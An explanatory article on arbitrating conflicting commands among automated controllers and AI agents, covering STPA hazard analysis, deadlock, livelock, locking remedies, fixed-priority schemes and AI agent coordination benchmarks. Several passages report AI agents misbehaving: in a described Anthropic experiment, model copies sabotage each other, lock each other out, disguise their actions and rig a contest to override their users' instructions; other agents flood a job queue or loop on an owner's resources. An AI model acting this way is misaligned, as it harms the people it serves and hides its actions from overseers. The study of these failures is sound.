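# How to decide between conflicting commands from several automated controllers

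## When commands from several controllers conflict

Arbitration between controllers means deciding whose command takes effect when several controllers act on one system and it cannot safely carry out all their commands. The problem is older than AI. A pilot and an autopilot can both move an aircraft's control surfaces, and a modern car has several computers that can each apply the brakes. The same problem arises wherever AI agents run computer systems. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by using tools and issuing commands over many steps. Two agents with different tasks can observe the same failure and order different remedies, so there must be a rule for choosing between them. The rule may give the controllers a fixed ranking, arrange them in layers, count their votes, let one of them make the final decision, or refer the decision to a person.

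Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, describes a controller as something that sends control actions (here "commands") to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller contains a process model, which holds its current beliefs about the process, and a control algorithm, which selects the next command based on those beliefs. A controller can be a thermostat, a program, an AI agent or a person, though a person's process model is usually called a "mental model" and their control algorithm "operating procedures". Many errors originate in the process model. If an autopilot's model shows the aircraft descending when it is climbing, the autopilot will issue a command suited to descent. Each controller has its own process model, and these models may differ, so two controllers with the same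 goal can still issue incompatible commands.

Two or more commands conflict when a system cannot carry them out together, or when each is valid alone but they are unsafe together. The arbitration scheme is the rule that determines which command takes effect. The arbiter is the component that applies this rule, and may be a few lines of code, another language model or a person on call.

### One failure, three repairs

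Suppose a web service runs at a main site, with a standby site ready to take over. The operators install a new release and the service begins to fail. Three AI agents monitor it. The availability agent must keep the service reachable, the release agent manages the installation of new versions, and the security agent looks for intrusions and vulnerable software. Three repairs are possible: switch traffic to the standby site, restart the service, or roll back to the previous version. The agents rank these repairs as follows.

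| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability agent | Switch | Restart | Roll back |
| Release agent | Restart | Roll back | Switch |
| Security agent | Roll back | Switch | Restart |

None of the agents is malfunctioning. The availability agent ranks switching to the standby site first because that site can answer customers at once, whatever caused the fault, and ranks a rollback last because it is slow. The release agent's process model represents the new version as sound but badly started, so the agent ranks a restart first and a switch last, since a switch would leave the fault in place. The security agent treats the new code as suspect, so it ranks a rollback first and a restart last, since a restart would run that code again. Each repair is first in one ranking, second in another and last in the third, so the rankings alone don't favor any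 repair.

Only one repair can run at a time. A restart during a rollback, for instance, might bring the service up with a mix of files from the old and new versions.

The monitoring system reports that most requests are failing. Each agent updates its process model, and its control algorithm proposes either a single repair or a full ranking of repairs, depending on what the arbitration scheme needs. The agents send their proposals to the arbiter, not to the service. An agent that holds its own password for the service can bypass the arbiter, which makes the scheme merely advisory. The arbiter checks whether the proposals conflict (two proposals to restart would not) and, finding that these do, applies the scheme. If the scheme selects a restart, the arbiter sends that command to the service, holds back the other two and informs all three agents. The service restarts, the monitoring system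 reports whether the errors have stopped, and the loop begins again. If no decision arrives in time, the system takes its default action. That might be to leave everything as it is, which could let the failures continue.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies the Handbook's method to the danger of people losing control of AI, points out that hazards also arise after the right command is chosen, when a system fails to execute it properly or responds to it in an unexpected way. A hung server, for example, may ignore a command to restart. If the arbiter records the repair as "in progress" when it sends the command and never checks the result, it will keep refusing the other two repairs even though no repair is under way.

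### Contradiction, capacity and combination

The three repairs contradict one another because each is a different instruction to the same service for the same moment. Contradictory commands to one device are the easiest conflict to detect, since the arbiter only has to check whether two commands have the same target and different contents.

Requests that together exceed a capacity are a little harder to handle. Suppose the service's database accepts 100 connections, and the availability agent asks for 50 to warm up the standby site, the security agent for 40 to run a scan, and the release agent for 30 to run tests. The three requests total 120, but any two fit within the limit (90, 80 and 70 connections), so an arbiter that compares commands in pairs will approve all three. To catch the conflict, the arbiter has to keep a running total. It can then trim every request or make one agent wait,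 which are not options when commands contradict each other.

Some commands are safe alone but unsafe together. For example, the availability agent might take the main site out of service for repair, relying on the standby site, while the security agent takes the standby out of service to install a patch, relying on the main site. The commands have different targets and draw on no common quota, but together they leave customers with no service. An arbiter can't catch this conflict by checking for two commands to the same device, so someone has to identify the dangerous combination beforehand.

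### Searching for dangerous combinations

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in their Handbook, has four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a system state that will produce a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For the web service, the loss might be that customers cannot use it, and the hazard that no site can answer requests. Second, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands what, who has authority over whom, and what feedback comes back. Third, they look for unsafe control actions, and fourth, they work out how each could come about.

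The third step of STPA is the one relevant to conflicting commands. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* stresses that a command is unsafe only in particular contexts. For example, taking the main site out of service is harmless while the standby is running. The analyst therefore goes through each command and identifies the contexts in which it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time. Each entry in the resulting list names one controller, one command and one context, so a second controller appears only if the analyst thinks to include it in the context.

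Placke (2014), in *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, tried to remove that element of luck. His method starts from the unsafe control actions that STPA has already found and guides the analyst to the points where controllers may conflict. It is for control systems that different teams may have built without consulting one another, and analysts can use it from the concept stage onward. He tried it on three driver-assistance systems, which Placke, Thomas and Suo (2015) name in *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA*: Auto Hold, which keeps the brakes on once the car has stopped; Engine Idle Stop, which shuts off the engine at a standstill; and Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts speed to the car in front. They might conflict when the car in front moves off, with one system requesting power while another holds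 the brakes and the engine is off. The analysis found conflicts that would have kept the three from working together on the road. Placke and colleagues also claim that the method finds conflicts without listing every possible scenario, and so scales to systems with many controllers. One case study with three controllers is weak evidence for the claim about scale, but it does show that features that pass inspection individually can fail when combined.

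*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives a more exhaustive procedure. The analyst treats the controllers as one team and lists every combination of commands given and not given. With two controllers and two commands that either can issue, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, because each controller either gives or doesn't give each command. The analyst then checks whether each combination would be hazardous in some context.

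In the two-site example, suppose the availability agent and the security agent can each give two commands, "take the main site out" and "take the standby out". Both sites go down whenever at least one agent gives the first command and at least one gives the second, which happens in 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 cases. In seven of the nine, a single agent has given both commands, and an ordinary analysis of that agent alone would find the danger. In the other two, each agent takes out one site and neither has done anything wrong by its own standards. An analysis of one controller at a time can easily miss these two cases. The table also includes the case in which neither agent gives a command, which is hazardous too if, say, an intruder has got into the standby site.

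A second table lists the orders in which one controller's command can start or end relative to the other's, which gives eight cases for two controllers and two commands. Customers notice nothing if the availability agent finishes with the main site before the security agent starts on the standby, but if the two jobs overlap, the service is down for as long as they do.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Three agents that can each give three commands already produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and five agents with ten commands each produce about a million billion. Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), manages this with an algorithm that works through abstractions of the combinations and automates part of the search. The two sites again illustrate why abstraction helps. An analyst who first asks only whether any agent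 takes out each site has four cases. For the hazard of having no site left, only the case where both sites are taken out is dangerous and needs splitting up by agent.

Kopeikin directs the search at four authority problems that occur in teams: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. In the failing web service, a gap would mean that each agent leaves the rollback to another, so none of them orders it. In an overlap, two agents can both command the service, and one restarts it while the other is still rolling it back. A transfer goes wrong if the release agent hands the repair to the availability agent halfway through and the availability agent does not learn which steps are complete. In a mismatch, the availability agent might have permission to move traffic but not to start the standby site, which its task also requires.

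He calls the extended method STPA-Teaming and tried it on a design in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together. He found causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one system and comes from the method's inventor. Experience in service is also scarce. Kopeikin and colleagues sorted 101 interactions between controllers from the aerospace literature and found that designs not yet in use had more complex forms of collaboration than those already flying, though they warn that the sample is not representative.

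Both extensions of STPA are also harder to apply to AI agents, because they begin with a list of the commands that each controller can give. A braking system has a short list, but an agent that can type anything into a server's command line has none. Analysts cannot search the combinations of commands until somebody restricts the agent to named operations such as "restart" or "take the standby out".

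### Choosing one command or blending several

Instead of choosing one command, an arbiter can blend several into one, for instance by taking a weighted average. This is called command fusion. If one controller commands a vehicle to steer 4 degrees left and another commands 6, then 5 degrees will probably satisfy both. Averaging works only if the commands are quantities on a common scale and the values between them are safe. The second condition fails more often than one might expect. If a tree is straight ahead, steering 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right would avoid it, but averaging the two commands would steer the vehicle into the tree.

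The three repairs already fail the first condition, because restarting, rolling back and switching are not amounts of anything. If switch is numbered 1, restart 2 and roll back 3, the agents' first choices average to 2, a restart. If the order is changed so that roll back is 2, the same votes average to a rollback, so the result comes from the numbering and not from the agents.

The arbiter has to choose between the repairs because fusing them would not settle the conflict. Fusion would be sensible if the agents disagreed only about how much traffic to move to the standby site. In this case, an operator can send a third of the traffic there, but that would be a fourth repair that no agent has proposed, and the other two thirds of the customers would still be waiting for someone to decide between a restart and a rollback. Doing the repairs one after another would not avoid the choice either,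 because someone must still decide which goes first.

### How a scheme can fail

When everything is working well, any scheme will produce some answer for the web service. The differences between schemes appear when part of the system breaks or the controllers start obstructing one another. Five terms describe what can happen then.

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops or misdirects the whole system. The arbiter is the obvious candidate because every repair passes through it. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together, such as when all three agents run on the same language model and misread an error message in the same way. Adding agents protects against the failure of one of them, but not against a fault they all share.

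The remaining terms concern controllers that are all working properly. In a deadlock, each controller waits for another and none can proceed. For example, the release agent will not restart the service until the security agent has cleared the new version, but the security agent cannot check the version until the service is running. In a livelock, controllers keep acting but undo or obstruct one another's work, so nothing is achieved. Kopeikin and colleagues describe a drone fleet whose automated controller revises its proposed plan so often that the human operator is always reviewing and never gets to approve one. In starvation, one controller's commands are put off indefinitely while others proceed. This would happen to the security agent if its request for a rollback went to the back of the queue each time the availability agent found something more urgent.

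## How AI agents deadlock or undo each other's work

Controllers can share a system without a central arbiter if they use locks. A lock gives one controller exclusive use of part of the system until that controller releases it. Suppose the operators of the failing web service set up two locks. Whoever holds the deployment lock may change the installed version, and whoever holds the router lock may change which site receives the traffic. An agent takes the locks it needs for a repair, does the work and releases them. The first agent to get its locks goes ahead, so nobody has to choose between the agents.

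A rollback and a site switch each need both the deployment lock and the router lock. To roll back, the security agent first takes the deployment lock, so that nobody installs anything else in the meantime, and then the router lock, so that it can steer customers away from each server while the files change. To switch sites, the availability agent first takes the router lock, so that it can move the traffic, and then the deployment lock, so that nobody changes the version on the standby site as customers arrive.

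At noon the security agent takes the deployment lock and starts reading error logs. A minute later the availability agent takes the router lock and starts checking the standby site. At 12:02 the security agent requests the router lock, finds it taken and waits. At 12:03 the availability agent requests the deployment lock and waits too. Each agent will release its lock only when its repair is finished, and neither can finish without the lock the other holds. The service stays down until somebody intervenes.

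### Four conditions for a deadlock

A deadlock of this kind needs four conditions to hold at once:

- **Exclusive use.** Only one agent at a time can hold the deployment lock, and the same goes for the router lock.
- **Holding while waiting.** The security agent keeps the deployment lock while it waits for the router lock.
- **No forced release.** Nobody can take a lock away from the agent that holds it.
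- **Circular wait.** The security agent waits for the availability agent, which waits for the security agent. With more agents the circle can be longer.

Take away any one of them and the agents cannot deadlock, so every remedy is an attack on at least one of the four.

The risk grows with the time an agent holds one lock before asking for the next. The two agents deadlock whenever they take their first locks within that gap of each other. Suppose each takes its first lock at a random moment in the same ten minutes. Ordinary programs that took a hundredth of a second between the first lock and the second would deadlock about once in 30,000 tries. With a gap of two minutes, the chance is 1 − (8/10)² = 36%. AI agents do leave gaps like that. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a language model reasons for seconds or minutes between actions that take milliseconds, and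 that other agents may change the system several times in the meantime.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with two-phase locking, a standard database method in which each participant takes locks as it needs them and keeps them all until it has finished. On ten sets of tasks in which agents competed for the same resources, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another.

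### The dining philosophers

The standard illustration of deadlock is a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, each waits for the fork held by the neighbour on the right.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers puzzle. Copies of one model play all five philosophers. At each step, each copy learns whether its two forks are free and chooses to take the left one, take the right one, release what it holds or wait. A philosopher who has both forks at the end of a step eats and puts them down. In the simultaneous mode all five choose at once, and in the sequential mode they take turns, so each sees the result of the previous move. An episode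 lasts up to 30 steps. The standard instructions name the puzzle and tell the models to avoid deadlock.

The test already had a tie-break that gave a contested fork to the philosopher with the lower number. This rule fully settles two claims to one resource, but it doesn't prevent the classic deadlock. When all five philosophers reach left, they reach for five different forks, so every request succeeds without a tie. Philosopher 1 then wants a fork that a neighbour already holds, and having a low number doesn't allow a philosopher to take it. The deployment and router locks got stuck in the same way. Each lock was free when an agent asked for it, so an arbiter that looked at one lock at a time would have approved both requests.

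Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran five models and, for comparison, a program that chose among the legal moves at random.

| Player | Episodes in each mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% | 0% |

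None of the models beat random choice at avoiding deadlock when all the agents moved at once. This makes some sense because five copies of one model with the same instructions and the same view of the table tend to make the same move, while five random players seldom do. The samples are small, though. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's deadlock rate (11% to 47%) overlaps the one for random choice (5% to 30%), so the two may not differ. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok did do better than the random player on another measure, eating more meals per step.

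In these figures, "deadlock" means either of two things. The first is a state in which every fork is held but no philosopher has two, which the test counts as soon as it occurs, even though a philosopher could still put a fork down. The second is an episode that runs out of time before everyone has eaten enough. Claude's 60% deadlock rate in the sequential mode came mostly from running out of time, because it chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini.

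The researchers then changed the arrangements around Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most, and kept the simultaneous mode.

| Arrangement | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, no messages | 30 | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.532 |
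| Instruction to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5% | 0.585 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at times | 20 | 0% | 0.275 |
| Rule for which fork to take first | 20 | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers and ten forks | 30 | 10% | 1.111 |

One round of messages barely helped, probably because all five copies announce their plans at the same time and can't adjust to one another before they move. Three rounds give them that chance. Even then, Gemini's copies did what they had announced only 76% of the time, and the messaging required four to five times as many calls to the model. Showing each copy the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

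Under a one-paragraph rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers take the left. With five places, everyone then takes forks in an order consistent with a single ranking of the forks, so the philosophers can't end up in a circle, each waiting for the next. A deadlock rate of 0% in 20 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

Ten philosophers deadlocked less often than five because a deadlock requires everyone in the circle to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with more philosophers. Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate also fell, from 76.7% to 16.7%. This doesn't help the web service much, since its two agents and two locks form the smallest possible circle.

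Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. Their evidence that the protocol matters is stronger than their evidence that capability does not. Changing the protocol cut one model's deadlock rate from 90% to zero, but under an identical protocol, the rates for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by far more than chance would explain. They also tested the changes only on Gemini, except for the size of the table and the single round of messages.

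*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) reports a similar test of newer models, with five philosophers and 30 episodes per model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%, so deadlock had not gone away in these newer models. The results don't establish that Anthropic's model has improved or that OpenAI's has got worse, because the philosophers took turns in a shuffled order, an episode lasted only five rounds, and there was no random player to compare them with.

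A smaller model, Mistral-Small 24B, deadlocked in about 17% of episodes, less often than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in 30 episodes its philosophers did not eat a single meal. The scoring formula gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock, so Mistral scored 0.83, close to the 0.85 of Grok 4.2, whose philosophers did eat. An operator who counts only deadlocks could similarly overrate repair agents that avoid deadlock but repair nothing.

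### Overwritten work and livelock

Operators could prevent deadlock by removing the locks, but the agents could then damage one another's work without noticing. Yang and colleagues describe the simplest case, which database engineers call a lost update. Two agents read the same file, each changes a different part of its own copy, and each writes the whole file back. The second write erases the first agent's change, but both agents report success.

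Lyu and colleagues recorded a subtler case on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a service together. A faulty release had left several components on a bad version. One agent listed the affected components and began repairing them. A second agent was assigned to create a test copy of one component, which would later receive a little of the traffic. It read the component's version before the repair and created the copy after the first agent had made its list. The first agent repaired everything on the list but missed the new copy, which was built on the bad version. This would not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started. A rule against touching each other's components would not have helped, because the two agents never wrote to the same one. Across the ten sets of tasks, agents with no coordination were fast, but only 13% of their trials ended correctly.

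When agents do notice and correct one another's changes, they may end up in a livelock. Lyu and colleagues give a minimal example in which one agent has to set *x* to half of *y* and another has to set *y* to half of *x*. Suppose *x* and *y* are the numbers of database connections that the main site and the standby site may use, and both start at 64. If the first agent works alone and then the second, the main site gets 32 connections, the standby gets 16, and both agents are done. If instead each agent learns of every change and corrects its own setting to match, the main site goes to 32, the standby to 16, the main site to 8, the standby to 4, and so on. Each correction follows the agent's own instructions, but together they leave the service with no connections.

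A shared order of work would satisfy both agents in that example, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which no order could satisfy all the agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told three copies of one model to translate the same Python program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each worked from its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested, and says that something similar in real use suggested the experiment.

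All the models soon took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: settlement by force, in which one agent shut the others out; settlement by passivity, in which all but one gave up; truce, in which all three agreed on how to end the conflict; and no settlement. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs were settled by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

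Despite the 98% figure, some of the Mythos runs went through a lockout before the agents reversed it, and those minutes would matter on a live service. A truce also doesn't mean that anyone got the migration they had asked for. Some agents cleaned up and asked for a person to intervene, which is itself a way to settle the conflict. In several Mythos 5 episodes the agents invented their own arbitration scheme, a contest to see which language ran the program fastest, and the losers accepted the result over their own users' instructions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had tilted the contest by looking for measures that would seem neutral but still favour it. Anthropic was testing its own models, and the three agents in a run were always copies of each other, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen between models from different companies.

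Agents can also obstruct one another without disagreeing. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Making such frequent requests makes sense for one agent if the others don't, but they all did it. Anthropic found similar conformity elsewhere. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch.

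A loop may begin with an instruction. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report that a person who owned neither of two agents told them to answer each other's messages, each time with some thoughts and a follow-up question. The instruction didn't say when to stop. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) put the exchange at nine days or more and about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The later web version gives about one hour, after which the agents shut down their own scheduled message jobs. The hour is the better figure because the researchers had an AI agent check the paper against the logs when they built the website (Shapira 2026, home page). The exchange wasn't livelock in the strict sense, since neither agent undid anything, and the pair even designed a coordination protocol. But it used the owner's resources on a task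 the owner had never set.

### Remedies and their costs

**A global order for taking locks** prevents a circular wait. Each lock gets a number, such as 1 for the deployment lock and 2 for the router lock, and an agent may request only locks with higher numbers than any it already holds. In a circle of waiting agents, each would be waiting for a higher-numbered lock held by the next. The numbers would rise all the way around the circle, so the first agent's lock would need a number higher than itself, which is impossible. The tie-break at the philosophers' table could not prevent a circular wait because it ranked the agents rather than the locks.

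Under this order, the availability agent must ask for the deployment lock before it touches the router. It finds the lock taken and waits without holding the router, so the security agent can take the router and finish its rollback. The drawback is delay. If the rollback takes 20 minutes and a switch would have restored the service in two, customers wait an extra 18 minutes because the security agent took the lock first. An ordering rule can also be unfair. With five philosophers at the table, it gave Gemini's philosophers the most meals of any arrangement but also the most unequal shares, with a fairness score of 0.409, where 1 means equal shares.

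The order also requires an agent to know early which locks it will need. A braking program knows this, but an AI agent often works out its plan as it goes. If it discovers halfway through a switch that it needs lock 1 while holding lock 2, it has to release lock 2 and start again. Taking every lock at the outset avoids that and means the agent never holds one lock while waiting for another, but it also blocks parts of the system the agent may never use. Whichever version the operators choose, the software that grants the locks should enforce it by refusing requests that break the rule. Gemini followed the rule when its instructions contained it, but instructions alone can't prevent an agent from breaking it.

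**Timeouts** also address holding while waiting. An agent that has waited too long releases everything it holds and tries again later, whereas a lease limits how long an agent may hold a lock. The limit is hard to choose. If a healthy rollback takes between 5 and 15 minutes, a 3-minute limit will make the availability agent give up when nothing is wrong, and a 20-minute limit will leave a real deadlock in place for 20 minutes with the service down. Database transactions finish in milliseconds, so a database can set a limit many times longer than normal work takes without leaving deadlocks in place for long. Agents that think for minutes leave much less room between a limit that is too short and one that is too long.

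**Forced release** lets a supervising program take a lock away from an agent. The program records which agents are waiting for which others, and when it finds a circle, it cancels one agent's work and gives that agent's lock to another. Databases do this routinely because they can erase a cancelled transaction's changes. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents usually act on live systems, where changes take effect at once and the supervisor has no general way to reverse them. If the supervisor takes the deployment lock from the security agent halfway through the rollback, some servers run the old version and some the new, so the service is in worse condition than before when the availability agent gets the lock.

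One way to make agents' changes reversible is to build every tool with three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second makes the change, and the third restores the earlier state. For instance, before deleting a database, the tool copies its contents. This takes time and storage on every change, and it works only if agents are restricted to tools built this way. A sent email or a completed payment cannot be undone, so such actions have to wait until no other agent's work can invalidate them.

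A supervisor can also wrongly conclude that agents are stuck. The looping experiment in *Agents of Chaos* grew out of a false alarm. An owner panicked and shut down one of two agents that seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers later called the shutdown an overreaction.

**Randomised retry** deals with the livelock that other remedies can create. If both repair agents reach their time limit, release their locks and try again at the same times, they turn a deadlock into a livelock. If each agent instead waits a random whole number of minutes from 1 to 10, then takes both its locks in quick succession, they collide again only when they draw the same number. This happens one time in ten, and two collisions in a row happen one time in a hundred. The earlier agent starts after 3.85 minutes on average, so customers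 face nearly four more minutes of failure. With many agents, the range of waiting times has to be wider, and engineers commonly double it after each failed attempt. This rule would have suited the agents that flooded the job queue.

The random numbers should come from an ordinary random number generator, because two copies of one model that each pick a "random" delay by reasoning about it may well pick the same one, as the 18 agents did with their branch name. Gemini's philosophers avoided deadlock in all 20 episodes when instructed to wait a turn or two at times, but they ate only 0.275 meals per step. That was well under half of what they ate with a rule for the order in which to pick up forks, and slightly less than the random player ate.

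Another way to avoid livelock is to decide beforehand whose work counts as coming first. CoAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, puts the agents in order at the start but lets them all work at the same time. When an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the later one receives a notice and decides whether its own work needs correcting. Earlier agents get no notices about later agents' changes. In the example with the connections, the first agent sets the main site to 32, the second is notified and sets the standby to 16, and the exchange stops because the first is not notified in turn. By its inventors' own measurements on the ten sets of tasks, CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as agents working one after another, used about 15% more tokens and came within 5% of the same correctness. The method also depends on the agents' judgement, and in 5% of trials DeepSeek v4 flash,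 a cheap model, misjudged whether a notice mattered.

The remaining option is to give each agent its own copy of the system, which can work well for code. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system called CAID that scored 63.3% when agents worked on separate copies and merged them afterwards. It scored 55.5% when the agents shared one copy, slightly below the 57.2% scored by a single agent. However, repair agents can't each have their own copy of a live service and the customers using it.

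Locks that agents keep until they finish, and CoAgent's notices, are meant to produce the result that the agents would have reached by working one after another. Lyu and colleagues state that this is only good enough if each agent can do its job properly whatever the others did before it. The two agents on the cluster met that condition, and so do many ordinary tasks. The three agents in Anthropic's migration experiment did not. Even with perfect locks, each would have moved the program to its own language in turn, and the last agent's choice would have stood. The three repairs to the web service have the same problem. Locks taken in a good order will let the agents roll back, restart and switch in turn without a collision, but the operators need a rule that picks one repair and stops the other two.

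## Fixed priority among controllers

The simplest rule that picks one repair and stops the others is a ranking of the controllers, which the operators write down before anything goes wrong. The arbiter then works in rounds:

1. Collect the commands that the controllers have proposed.
2. Discard the invalid ones, such as a command from an agent without permission to give it, or a switch to a standby site that is down.
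3. Execute the command from the highest-ranked controller that still has one, and hold back every command that conflicts with it.
4. When that command has finished or failed, start again.

If nothing survives the second step, the system takes its default action.

*Control Arbitration* (O'Reilly, 2005), an MIT lecture on robots, describes a common way to run this loop. Each controller keeps a flag up for as long as it needs control, and the arbiter carries out the command of the highest-ranked controller whose flag is up. When that controller lowers its flag, the next-highest-ranked controller with its flag up takes over, and no extra command is needed to cancel the old one.

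### What the ranking decides

Suppose the operators of the failing web service rank the availability agent first, the release agent second and the security agent third. All three agents propose their first choices, the arbiter switches traffic to the standby site, and customers have a working service after two minutes. If the operators had reversed the ranking, the arbiter would have ordered a rollback and customers would have waited 20 minutes.

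The failure is the same in both cases. Perhaps the new version started before its database was ready, and a restart would have repaired the service in one minute. Neither ranking would have chosen the restart, because the arbiter never compares the repairs. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, and each agent comes first in two of them, so each repair wins under two rankings whatever caused the failure. The cause can affect the outcome only by changing what the top-ranked agent proposes.

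The lower ranks matter when the top-ranked agent is silent or its command is invalid. Suppose the ranking is availability, security, release, and the arbiter discards the availability agent's command to switch to the standby site because that site is down. If each agent has sent a single proposal, the arbiter moves on to the security agent's rollback. If each has sent a full list, the arbiter could instead try the availability agent's second choice, a restart. Operators can easily overlook this choice, but they have to make it, because both options are reasonable readings of "highest rank wins" and lead to different repairs.

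A fixed ranking ignores the merits of the competing commands, but it is fast and predictable. Two controllers never tie, the order in which proposals arrive within a round makes no difference, and the controllers don't have to negotiate. This makes a ranking a useful fallback for more elaborate schemes. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) describes a system for robots directed by language models. The system first compares two other properties of competing actions, then uses a fixed rank to break any remaining tie. The smart-home system in *S5-SHB Agent* (2026) uses fixed ranks when its other methods of settling a conflict fail.

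### Other ways to assign ranks

Operators can rank controllers separately for each resource. BACnet, a communication standard for heating, ventilation and other building systems, does this for each setting that several controllers may command. According to the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization*, each such setting has 16 slots, and slot 1, which has the highest priority, is for manual commands that protect life. The value in the highest-priority occupied slot takes effect, and a stored default applies when all the slots are empty. If a ventilation fan has "off" from a timetable in slot 16 and "on" from a firefighter in slot 1, it runs until somebody empties slot 1. If the firefighter forgets to do so, the timetable cannot turn the fan off.

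Separate rankings for each lock can also cause a deadlock. Suppose the availability agent ranks first for the router lock and the security agent ranks first for the deployment lock. A switch and a rollback each need both locks. Even if the two agents request both locks at the same time, each gets one and waits for the other. A single ranking would give both locks to one agent.

A ranking can also change with the operating mode. The availability agent might rank first while customers are getting errors, and the security agent at all other times. O'Reilly warns that such schemes are hard to debug, because the code doesn't readily show which controller will win. The designer has to identify every condition that affects the order, make sure that two controllers never have equal rank, and check for conditions that reorder the controllers in a cycle. The web service could easily get into such a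 cycle, which is a livelock, even though the arbiter follows its rule at every step. The availability agent moves customers to the standby site, so the errors stop and the security agent ranks first. The security agent then takes the standby site down to inspect it, the errors return, and the availability agent ranks first again.

O'Reilly quotes the roboticist Joseph Jones, who held that a fixed ranking can almost always work if the designer has divided up the problem well. Jones was writing about robots, where one designer can adjust the behaviours to fit together. This is seldom possible with AI agents that have different owners and tasks.

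In the remaining variants, the designer doesn't choose the ranking. With a rotating rank, the top-ranked controller moves to the bottom after each round and the others move up one place. With random tickets, the arbiter picks a new ranking at random. Both work well when the requests are alike and keep coming, as when agents take turns on a test machine, but they are less suitable for choosing a repair. Under rotation, the minute when the service failed would determine whether the arbiter ordered a switch or a rollback. If the errors continued, the next round might start a different repair before the last one had taken effect.

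### Starvation

Rotation and tickets exist mainly to prevent starvation, the standard weakness of a fixed ranking. Suppose the availability agent and the release agent each have a command ready in 80% of rounds, independently of each other. The security agent, ranked third, gets a turn only when neither has a command ready, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of rounds. It waits 25 rounds on average, or about two hours if a round takes five minutes. If the availability agent always has a command ready, the security agent never gets a turn.

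Starvation can also reinforce itself. If the new version keeps breaking the service, each failure gives the availability agent another urgent job, which again delays the rollback that would end the failures.

With three agents and a rotating rank, an agent with a valid request loses at most two rounds in a row. With random tickets, losing streaks have no upper limit, but long ones are unlikely. The chance that an agent loses eight contested rounds in a row is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. Another remedy is ageing, in which a command gains rank as it waits. Ageing guarantees that every command eventually runs, but unless the operators cap the gain, a routine scan that has waited all day could outrank an emergency switch.

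### A test of five rules

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, compared fixed rank, rotation and random tickets with two alternatives. Their agents move on a grid. At each tick of a clock, every agent sees the same snapshot and proposes a step to a neighbouring square or stays put, and one of five rules settles the proposals:

- **Joint rejection** refuses every request for a contested square.
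- **Sequential commitment** processes the requests one at a time, each against the state that the previous one left behind.
- **Fixed rank** lets the agent with the better permanent number win.
- **Random tickets** draw the ranks by lot, without regard to the order of arrival.
- **Rotation** moves the ranking on by one place at each tick.

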